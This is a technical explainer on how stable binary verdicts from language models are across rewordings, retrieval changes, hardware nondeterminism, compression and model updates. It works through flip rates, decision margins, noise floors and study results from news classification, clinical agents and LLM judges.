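# Stability of yes-or-no decisions by language models when inputs, retrieved documents or model versions change

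## Binary decisions by language models and what stability means

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Companies use language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the documents on file support a claim, whether a contract complies with a policy, or whether a case needs a person's attention. A binary decision is an output restricted to two answers, such as true/false or yes/no, that a person or program then acts on, and the verdict is the answer given.

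A model's verdict on a case can change for irrelevant reasons, for example because someone rewords the claim or adds an unrelated document to the collection, or because the company hosting the model alters it. A flip is a change of verdict on the same case between two conditions, and the flip rate is the share of cases that flip. A system is stable to the extent that its flip rate stays low when nothing relevant to the correct answer has changed.

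Binary decisions by language models already have consequences in several fields. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, write that short closed answers influence processes including clinical triage, policy assessment and public opinion analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two content moderation models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion about where the content falls under that policy. The developer then decides how to use the conclusion. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal AI asked 40 models whether each of 1,985 synthetic messages was an attack. In live use, the company removes a message from the inbox when a model labels it an attack, so a wrong "yes" hides a legitimate email from its recipient. Other developers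 use models to check facts, screen documents, and grade another model's answers as pass or fail.

### From prompt to action

An online shop might draft replies to customers automatically and check the factual claims in each reply before sending it. One draft contains the claim "Customers may return opened headphones within 30 days." The checking program puts this claim in a prompt, the text given to the language model, with an instruction to answer "true" if the shop's documents support the claim and "false" otherwise.

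The model has no copy of the shop's current policies, so the program has to search for passages relevant to the claim and supply them, a process called retrieval. In the common arrangement, which OpenAI describes in its developer documentation, software converts the query into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), finds similar vectors in a database and adds the matching chunks of text to the prompt. The chunks it finds depend on the corpus snapshot, meaning the document collection and search index at a given moment.

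The model then processes the whole prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which it builds text. Suppose that "true" gets a logit of 4.1 and "false" a logit of 3.3, and that every other token scores too low to matter. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. With two candidates it comes to

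P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.1 − 3.3)/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At T = 1 the probability of "true" is 69%. If the program samples from these probabilities, about three runs in ten return "false" on exactly the same prompt. Raising T to 2 brings "true" down to 60%, and lowering it to 0.5 lifts it to 83%. The interface specification in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) allows values from 0 to 2. Greedy decoding drops the lottery and always takes the token with the highest score, which is what developers usually intend when they set the temperature to zero. Some models do not offer the choice: GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

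Real scores are often far more lopsided than 4.1 against 3.3. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, posted the log-probabilities behind a one-word label. "Good" had almost all of the probability and "bad" had a log-probability of −13.75, so the odds were more than 900,000 to one. The list also included "good" with a space in front of it, which is a separate token for the same label, so a program that uses probabilities should add the probabilities of both tokens.

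After the model produces its token, the program parses the output, converting the text into a value that code can use, such as the value of a field named "supported" in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The shop sends the reply if the value is "true" and holds it for a member of staff if the value is "false". Nothing after the parsing step records the model's odds of 69 to 31, so the customer gets the same email as they would at odds of 900,000 to one.

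In the autumn of 2026 several companies began to sell decision models, which shorten this path. A decision model takes some content and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer, often without generating any text. With an ordinary language model, as TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) explains, the developer has to request a label, interpret it and check that it fits the expected schema. TypeSafe published its decision model, Jev, in September. OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on 6 October, advertising "typed answers" at ten times the speed of its general interface, and made it generally available on 22 October. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) traces the demand to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and must repeatedly decide whether to continue, retry or ask a person. One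 request to the Decisions API can hold up to 400 questions, so a flip rate of 1% means an average of four changed answers per full request.

For a true/false question, the Decisions API returns a probability between 0 and 1, and the developer's code turns it into a verdict. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* gives the example of a product photograph that scores 0.92 for damage. If that score exceeds the developer's threshold, the application can flag the item for manual review. With a threshold of 0.90, a drop in the score from 0.91 to 0.89 is enough to reverse the verdict, and the item is no longer sent to review. Stability therefore depends a good deal on the decision margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold.

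The model's name is also part of the path. A pinned version is an identifier that the provider says refers to one fixed model. An alias is a name that the provider may later point to a different model. The model list in OpenAI's documentation contains both the dated "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" and plain "gpt-5.5". Another OpenAI name, "chat-latest", is an alias, and the company updated the model behind it in June, August and October 2026. Repairs can also change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

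### Four separate properties

The word "reliable" is too vague to describe what the shop wants from its checker. It covers at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Format validity means that the output has the required form, for example a JSON field holding true or false. Providers can largely guarantee this. OpenAI's structured outputs feature, for example, makes responses follow a schema the developer defines. But both "true" and "false" satisfy the schema, so checking the format doesn't detect a flip from one to the other.

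Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. Measuring it requires a set of correct answers, and the result depends on how those were chosen. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models classify the sentiment of 1,350 financial news articles. The models' verdicts matched a commercial news service's labels 76% to 88% of the time, but matched what the market did afterwards no more often than chance.

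Stability can be measured without knowing the correct answers, because it only compares verdicts with each other. Megahed and colleagues ran each article five times per model and found that all five runs agreed on 90% to 98% of the articles. That figure doesn't depend on how accuracy is measured, even though the models did about as well as chance on one measure. The rate at which verdicts differ between identical runs is the noise floor. To estimate how much disagreement a new wording causes, a tester subtracts the noise floor from the rate of disagreement between the two wordings. The result is the excess disagreement. For example, if two identical runs differ on 2% of cases and two wordings differ on 5%, the excess is three percentage points.

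The last property is agreement with earlier behaviour, meaning that the system's current verdicts match those it gave when its owner tested and accepted it. A system can lose this agreement and still be perfectly consistent from one run to the next. Alhetelah and Ahmad put 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, to five models that could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Across the paraphrases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its own majority answer about 90% of the time, and DeepSeek Reasoner about 91%. Yet Claude's answers matched each other model's on only 33% to 48% of prompts. An operator who switched between Claude and DeepSeek would have seen almost no difference in consistency, but more than half of the answers would have changed. Because these were opinion questions, neither set of answers can be called more accurate.

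A checker that always answers "no" is useless, even though its output is always valid, its answers never flip and they always match its past answers. If it is asked whether each of 1,000 documents breaches a policy, and 50 do, it is 95% accurate but finds none of the 50.

A checker that usually gives the same answer can look stable even if it ignores the document. If it answers "no" at random 95% of the time, two runs will agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is calculated as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, and the random checker scores zero. In the opinion study, Alhetelah and Ahmad describe the raw consistency of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo as high, but the kappa between original questions and their paraphrases was 0.665 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only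 0.307 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Flips and accuracy

Many teams test a new version of a system by comparing its accuracy with that of the old one. For binary decisions, this comparison can miss changes in individual answers, because accuracy stays the same when the new version corrects as many old errors as it introduces new ones.

Run n cases under two conditions, say with the old model and the new one, and suppose that each case has one correct answer, the same under both. If the two verdicts on a case differ, then one is "true" and the other "false", so exactly one of them is right. Every flip therefore changes correctness. Let b be the number of flips from right to wrong, the harmful flips, and c the number from wrong to right. Then

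flip rate = (b + c)/n

change in accuracy = (c − b)/n.

The two kinds of flip add up in the first line and cancel in the second. Here is a case with n = 1,000 and b = c = 40:

| | Right under the new condition | Wrong under the new condition |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the old condition | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong under the old condition | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy is 90% both before and after, but 80 verdicts, 8% of the total, have changed. A report that gives only the accuracy figure would leave this out. In the shop, those 80 replies would take a different route, which would be wrong for 40 of them.

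The formulas also imply that the flip rate is at least the change in accuracy and at most the sum of the two error rates. Two conditions that both score 90% may therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases, and a tester cannot tell from accuracy alone where in that range the system lies. If the tester also knows the flip rate, the number of harmful flips is b = n × (flip rate − change in accuracy)/2.

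None of this applies to tasks with more than two labels, because an answer can then change from one wrong label to another. Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* reports a test in which models sorted banking queries into closely related payment categories. Reversing or shuffling the list of categories changed four of 60 answers from a model named Laya and none from most of the others. Without the individual answers, one cannot tell whether those four changes lowered Laya's accuracy. In a binary task, each change would have made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

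The identity also requires that the correct answer stay the same. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the correct verdict on the headphones claim changes from "true" to "false", and a checker that changes its verdict to match is right both times.

The input, the retrieved documents or the model can change between two conditions. A small change to the input that should not alter the correct answer is called a perturbation. The retrieved documents may change because the corpus has moved to a new snapshot, and the model may change even if its name stays the same. Nobody can test every wording against every future index and model, so a claim of stability is meaningful only within stated limits. The validated operating envelope is the range of inputs, perturbations, corpus snapshots, model versions and settings within which someone has tested stability and claims it. Qualification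 is the documented testing that a system meets stated criteria for a stated use. OpenAI's *Working with evals* calls evaluation essential to building reliable applications, "especially when upgrading or trying new models". An old result does not automatically apply outside the envelope. If the shop tested English claims about returns on the 1 October index with "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", it has evidence about that combination, but not yet about claims in Spanish, the December index or whatever model the name "gpt-5.5" may refer to by then.

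## Why a small change can reverse a yes-or-no answer

A verdict near the threshold takes only a small shift to reverse. The model's logits make it possible to calculate how small.

### The margin and the boundary

Let z_yes and z_no be the model's logits for the two answers, and let m = z_yes − z_no. At a temperature of 1, the two-answer softmax formula from the shop example becomes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

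Greedy decoding answers "yes" when m is above 0, which means when P(yes) is above 0.5. A program that requires a probability above some other threshold t moves the boundary to

m = ln(t / (1 − t)).

For t = 0.9, the boundary is at m = 2.20. The decision margin is the distance, in logits, from m to the applicable boundary.

Now suppose that something lowers m by 0.2:

| m before | m after | P(yes) before | P(yes) after | Verdict under greedy decoding | Verdict with a threshold of 0.9 |
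|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | flips to "no" | stays "no" |
| 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.909 | 0.891 | stays "yes" | flips to "no" |
| 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.982 | 0.978 | stays "yes" | stays "yes" |

The case at m = 2.3 is safe under greedy decoding but borderline under the stricter threshold, even though the model's scores are the same. Changing the threshold therefore changes which cases are borderline.

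The same shift in m also changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. For a small shift d, P(yes) changes by about P(1 − P) × d. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.018 at 0.982, so the probability falls by five percentage points in the top row and by less than half a point in the bottom row.

### How likely a flip is

Usually nobody knows the shift in advance. A simple model treats it as random noise that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The verdict then flips if the noise points towards the boundary and exceeds the distance to it, which happens with probability

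Φ(−|m|/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (With a threshold other than 0.5, the decision margin takes the place of m.) If s is 0.1, a case at m = 0.1 flips 16% of the time, a case at 0.2 flips 2.3% of the time, and a case at 4 practically never flips. These figures compare a noisy run with the verdict the model would give without noise. Two noisy runs disagree more often, because either can flip. If each flips with probability q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 27% for the case at 0.1.

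The flip rate across a set of cases depends on how many of them lie near the boundary. For small shifts, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, approximates the flip rate as half the average size of the shift multiplied by the density of margins at zero. Suppose that 2% of a company's cases lie within 0.2 of the boundary, spread evenly, so that the density is 0.1 per unit of margin. With s = 0.1, the average size of the shift is 0.08 and the flip rate is about 0.4%. Doubling either the noise or the number of borderline cases would double the flip rate. A flip rate measured on easy cases is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on a harder set, even with the same model on the same server.

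### Where shifts come from when the text is identical

Even when the prompt is the same and the decoding is greedy, m often varies from run to run because of how computers add numbers.

A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and rounds after every addition. This means the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves the total at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its logits through many long sums, and a different order in any of them can change the last digits of m.

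*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, reports that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave the same result to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation, that the order of the calculations changes because the GPU's many cores finish their shares of the work in an unpredictable sequence. But multiplying a single row on its own gave a different result from multiplying the same row as part of a batch of 2,048.

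Servers process several customers' requests together as a batch. The kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on the GPU, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The server would repeat its output exactly if every customer sent the same requests again. But no customer can see or control the other requests, so from the customer's side the result varies with the load on the server.

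To see the effect on text, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The same calculation can also give different results on different types of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's standard library on three of its GPU types, and none gave identical bits on all three. They also found that a changed prompt can look like hardware noise. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight sends the model a different prompt. This raised the apparent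 divergence between GPUs by up to 37.6% in comparisons that would otherwise have matched. A tester measuring the noise floor therefore has to compare the full text that reaches the model, including anything the software adds.

### How large the shifts are

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the shift directly on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran each text alone, ran it alone again as a control, and then ran it in a batch of 32. At every position they recorded how far the gap between the two highest logits had moved. The control runs never produced a flip. The batch runs gave different results for three number formats, which differ in how many bits they use for a number's significant digits:

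| Number format | Bits for the digits | Standard deviation of the shift | 99.9% of shifts are no larger than | Flipped next-token choices, out of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

Developers commonly run models in BF16, which has the largest shifts. Using the standard deviation for BF16, the formula gives a case at m = 0.1 a 12% chance of flipping. In FP16 the chance is negligible. Consistent with the theory, all 62 flips in another FP16 run came from the 4.3% of positions where the gap was below 0.05.

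The normal distribution describes this noise only roughly. About half of the shifts in FP16 and BF16 were exactly zero, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, as expected if the kernels switch between a few fixed ways of adding. The formula also understates the rare large shifts. With a standard deviation of 0.084, 99.9% of normally distributed shifts would be smaller than 0.28, but the measured cutoff was 0.375.

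The noise can disappear at some text lengths. For one version of the model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no shifts in the gap with 512-token texts at any batch size they tried. With 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16, the gap shifted at about 54% of positions. A team that tested only 512-token prompts would record a noise floor of zero, which would be wrong for its shorter prompts.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured variation in token probabilities instead of counting flips. They put an exam question into a batch with one to fifteen others, ran it 50 times, and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied at each step. They stopped comparing once any run had produced a different token, so that every comparison used the same preceding text. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, all in BF16, on three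 NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910.

About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the ten candidates at each step have a probability near zero, where little variation is possible, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of stability. The variation was largest for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and very small near 0 and 1. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the pattern comes from the softmax, as the factor P(1 − P) predicts. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run might be enough to estimate how exposed a model is, since its token probabilities show how many choices were close. The idea is attractive for one-token verdicts, but they did not test it on them.

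They also found that the variation grew with batch size for every model and GPU. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect of batch size, with a difference of 3% between the smallest and largest batches. The results may disagree because the first study measured the spread of probabilities over many runs, while the second measured how much a logit gap shifted between running alone and running in a batch, but neither study establishes this.

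### Chaos near a tie

A rounding error in an early layer passes through all the later layers and can grow along the way. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) traced this growth by making tiny changes to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32, and found three regimes that depend on the size of the change.

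In the stable regime, the input change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same to the last bit. In one example mapped in detail, the limit was a change of around 10⁻¹⁰. Changes just large enough to survive rounding fall in a chaotic regime, where rounding errors grow through the layers and dominate, and the direction of the original change hardly matters. Much larger changes fall in a signal-dominated regime, where the output depends on what changed in the input. Higher precision moves these limits to smaller scales but does not remove them.

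They then adjusted the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens were almost exactly tied, and mapped which token ranked first at points around the tie. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and each map contained roughly 800 separate regions. Near such a tie, there is no practical way to predict which token will rank first, even though each calculation is deterministic. This partly justifies treating the shift as random.

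The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary cases, because the researchers constructed the tie and because changing a word moves the embedding by far more than the distances on the map. Islam and colleagues also suggest that this instability causes many failures in systems of cooperating AI agents, but they did not test that.

### Removing the noise, and what it costs

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the order can change: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model combines information from different positions in the text. Attention was the hardest to rewrite. The usual attention kernel might split 1,000 positions into four blocks of 250, and use a different number of blocks when the load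 changes. The batch-invariant version fixes the block size, for example with three blocks of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition depends only on the text.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's library. In a test with 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard server took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with improved attention took 42. These figures describe an early version that Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimizing.

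A model that is batch-invariant on one GPU may still give different results on another type. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, proposed LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. This makes rounding errors much smaller but does not fix the order of addition, so different GPUs usually give the same result but are not guaranteed to. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order. Their matrix multiplications matched bit for bit on all three GPU types, and the full system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The guarantee covers the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but not attention or the remaining operations.

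Only whoever runs the server can install such kernels, and they make a verdict repeatable without making it less borderline. A claim that scores m = 0.1 will get "true" on every identical run, so a team that relies on repeated runs will see perfect agreement. The verdict will still flip if a prompt change lowers m by 0.2.

### When the model reasons before it answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the model gives its verdict as a single token. Many models write out their reasoning first, and every token they write becomes part of the input for the next. If a rounding difference changes one early word, two runs can therefore produce different arguments. Because the verdict then follows different text in each run, m can shift by far more than any rounding error.

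Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same prompt whose answers diverged from one word onward. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model chose "know". In the second, it chose "have", which had a probability of 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

A longer answer is more likely to change because it contains more token choices that could flip. If each choice flips independently with probability p, an answer of n tokens changes somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, a small model solved school mathematics problems, and 197 of about 30,000 token choices (0.66%) flipped. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and for that length the formula predicts that 54% would change somewhere. The measured share was 53.8%.

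Most of these changes need not affect the verdict. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, and two different arguments can end in the same "yes". To measure the effect on final answers, Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using greedy decoding. On competition mathematics in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. In FP32 the variation almost disappeared for both.

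The reasoning models were allowed 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. The tasks were also open-ended, so the results don't measure how often yes-or-no verdicts flip. They do show that greedy decoding does little to keep a verdict stable when it follows a long text.

### How far the model's internal state can move

The margin measures the distance to the boundary in logits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure one step further back, in the model's hidden state h. This is the list of numbers that the last layer computes from the prompt. The model has an output vector w_i for each token i, and the token's logit is the product of w_i and h. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far h can move, in any direction, before the output probabilities change by more than a chosen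 tolerance ε:

δ = ε / √(Σ o_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²),

where o_i is the probability of token i and μ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by probability. If only "yes" and "no" have any probability, and D is the distance between their output vectors, this simplifies to

δ = ε / (√2 × P(1 − P) × D).

The factor P(1 − P) appears again, and it makes the bound about 14 times as large at m = 4 as at m = 0.1 for the same model and answer words. The bound now also depends on the distance D, which varies with the model and the words chosen for the answers. Two systems that both assign 98% probability to an answer may therefore tolerate different amounts of internal disturbance.

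The bound approximately limits the change in the probabilities, treating the response to a disturbance as linear. Despite its purpose, it doesn't directly measure the distance to a flip. With two answers, the shortest movement of h that reverses a greedy verdict is exactly |m|/D, which is 40 times as long at m = 4 as at m = 0.1. Across 309 varied prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the bound correlated negatively with the gap between the top two logits (−0.40) and very strongly with the number of tokens that shared the probability (0.95). A large bound can therefore mean that no token is clearly the most probable. A larger bound went with a larger gap only among prompts with a confident answer (0.62).

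In one of their examples, the model had to say whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. With no examples in the prompt, it answered "no" with a probability of 0.98 and a bound of 4.469. When the prompt included the false statement that 5.21 is greater than 5.8, it answered "yes" with a probability of 0.85 and a bound of 1.898. Another misleading prompt also produced "yes", with a bound of 0.680. Wrong answers, like right ones, can therefore vary in stability.

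### Compressed models

Changes to the model can also shift the margin. Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). Felicio compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. She gave each copy and its original the same text and counted how often their most probable next token differed.

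The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities, averaged over positions. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. For a question with only two answers, total variation is the average absolute change in P(yes), so an average change of two percentage points would suggest a flip rate of around 2%.

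However, Felicio studied next tokens in running text, and the rule depends on the margins being spread fairly evenly from zero upwards. If every case in a set had a margin of m = 2, a shift of 0.2 would change P(yes) by about two points but flip no greedy verdicts. Anyone who has both models should count the flips on their own cases, as Felicio also recommends.

Reports on compressed models give the Kullback–Leibler divergence more often than total variation. Both measure how far apart two probability distributions are. In comparisons between copies across different models and texts, where the two flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence had the higher flip rate in 11% of pairs. The copy with the lower total variation had the higher flip rate in 1%.

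Changes to a model can produce similar flip rates but very different changes in accuracy. Felicio describes two pruned versions of the Gemma 3 4B model with nearly the same flip rate on a set of mathematics problems. One lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Training for wider margins

If answers flip when margins are small, training might help by making small margins rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added to the usual training objective a penalty that applies whenever the margin between the model's two leading tokens is below a target. They set the target at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured logit shifts, because the leading logit could fall while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

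Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, the penalty cut the number of flips from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that changed anywhere from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips still had a typical gap of 0.125, because training does not change the hardware's arithmetic. An operator who needs a guarantee still has to deal with the largest shifts.

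The penalty did not help on a programming task or with some model families. All the training experiments used models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the penalty would work on the much larger models that companies use for decisions. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty already reduced flips by 22%.

### What the margin cannot tell an operator

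P(yes) = 0.98 can be read as a 98% chance that the verdict is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the verdicts it gives with this probability are correct. The formula for P(yes) does not ensure calibration. For instance, the penalty used by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty widens the gap in favour of the leading token, whether that token is right or wrong.

The margin can also be misleading when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the model has just written that the documents support the claim, it may give "true" a very large margin. This margin measures how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning the model wrote, but not the chance that a different word much earlier in that reasoning would have led to the opposite answer.

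Even this limited information is often unavailable. If an interface returns the log-probabilities of both answers, m is the log-probability of yes minus that of no. If it returns only P(yes), as OpenAI's Decisions API does, m is ln(P/(1 − P)). The operator can then refer cases with a small decision margin to a person. Calculating the Token Constraint Bound requires the model's internal state and output vectors, so in practice it requires an open model. If a model returns no token probabilities, as is the case with GPT-6 Astra, the operator can only ask again and see whether the answer changes.

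## Repeated runs of the same input

To measure the noise floor, a tester sends the same input several times and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. If k of R runs answer "yes", then k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 pairs disagree. For example, four "yes" answers in five runs give four disagreeing pairs out of ten, or 40%. The noise floor is the average of this percentage over all cases. It measures random variation in one set-up, so a low noise floor doesn't show that the verdicts are right or that they would stay the same if the input were reworded.

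### News articles at temperature zero

Megahed and colleagues used temperature zero throughout their news study. In each of the five runs, a model read an article and answered whether it would have a "positive" or "negative" effect on the company's share price the next day. According to the paper's abstract, 90% to 98% of articles received the same answer in all five runs. The results for individual models ranged more widely, from 76.2% for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98.4% for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o reached 92.3%, and five of the 14 models were below 90%.

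Some of the disagreement comes from answers in the wrong format. Megahed and colleagues counted invalid answers such as "neutral" as disagreement, even when all five runs gave invalid answers. About 6% of the answers from Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 Mini were invalid, compared with none from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemma 3 27B.

The share of unanimous cases also depends on the number of runs, since each extra run is another chance to disagree. A case with a 95% chance of "yes" on each run is unanimous in 77% of five-run trials but in only 60% of ten-run trials. Counting pairs avoids this problem. GPT-4o split four to one on 5.1% of the articles and three to two on 2.5%, so its noise floor was

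0.051 × 0.4 + 0.025 × 0.6 = 3.5%.

By the same calculation, the noise floor was 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% for Gemma 3 27B. In *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026), a model decided whether software projects followed a particular design method, and three runs agreed on 94.75% of the projects. When three runs disagree on a yes-or-no label, two of the three pairs differ, so the noise floor is two-thirds of the remaining 5.25%, or 3.5%. This is the same floor as GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o's agreement rate was lower, at 92.3%.

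Other tasks have produced much lower agreement than the news study, where 13 of the 14 models had a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an alpha close to 0.8 for the best model on SummaC, a test of whether summaries are faithful to their source texts. If two answers are equally common, an alpha of 0.8 means that two runs disagree 10% of the time. On MT-Bench, where models rate answers to open-ended questions, the three reported values ranged from 0.265 to 0.563. A noise floor measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to another.

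### Clinical decisions and the "instability floor"

Researchers often test a medical AI system for bias by changing only the patient's demographic description and counting how many decisions change. Some of those decisions would have changed even if the description had stayed the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how many, and they call this noise floor the "instability floor".

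Their agent takes a fictional patient through triage, test orders, reassessment, prescribing and documentation, with one model call per step. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. They ran 16 cases ten times each on a model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 4,320 pairs of repeated decisions, 374 disagreed, a floor of 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

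The floor was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so its high floor may partly reflect a vague question. For 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, all ten runs gave the same result. An answer at one step also becomes part of the prompt for later steps, so the floor for a late decision includes variation from earlier ones.

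Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, were at opposite ends of the range. Each model ran at its own default settings, which may explain part of the difference between models.

A bias test needs repeated runs of the same input for comparison. In a pilot with four patients, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed six of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description changed five. Without the repeat, the six changes could have been mistaken for evidence of bias. However, the researchers had reworded one prompt in the reference run, so the five changes may not all be noise.

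A flip rate close to the floor does not rule out bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if a new description raises the probability of a decision by 0.1, the expected disagreement exceeds the average of the two conditions' floors by only 0.1², or one percentage point. They recommend also testing whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other.

### Judges at two temperatures

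Lowering the temperature to zero removes much of the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to pick the better of two candidate responses, or declare a tie, for each of 29 tasks. The models judged each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and ten times at zero. The average share of runs that departed from a model's most common verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

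Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate. It is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. If a judge departs from its usual verdict in 10% of runs, two runs disagree 18% of the time. Ignoring ties, an average share of 13.3% corresponds to a noise floor between 13.3% and 23%, depending on how evenly the departures are spread across tasks.

Changes in verdict were spread very unevenly across tasks. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight of the 29 tasks, but differed from its most common verdict in more than 20% of runs on another eight. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still varied on seven tasks, and on one of them half the runs differed from the most common verdict. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than they would be if the better response were more obvious.

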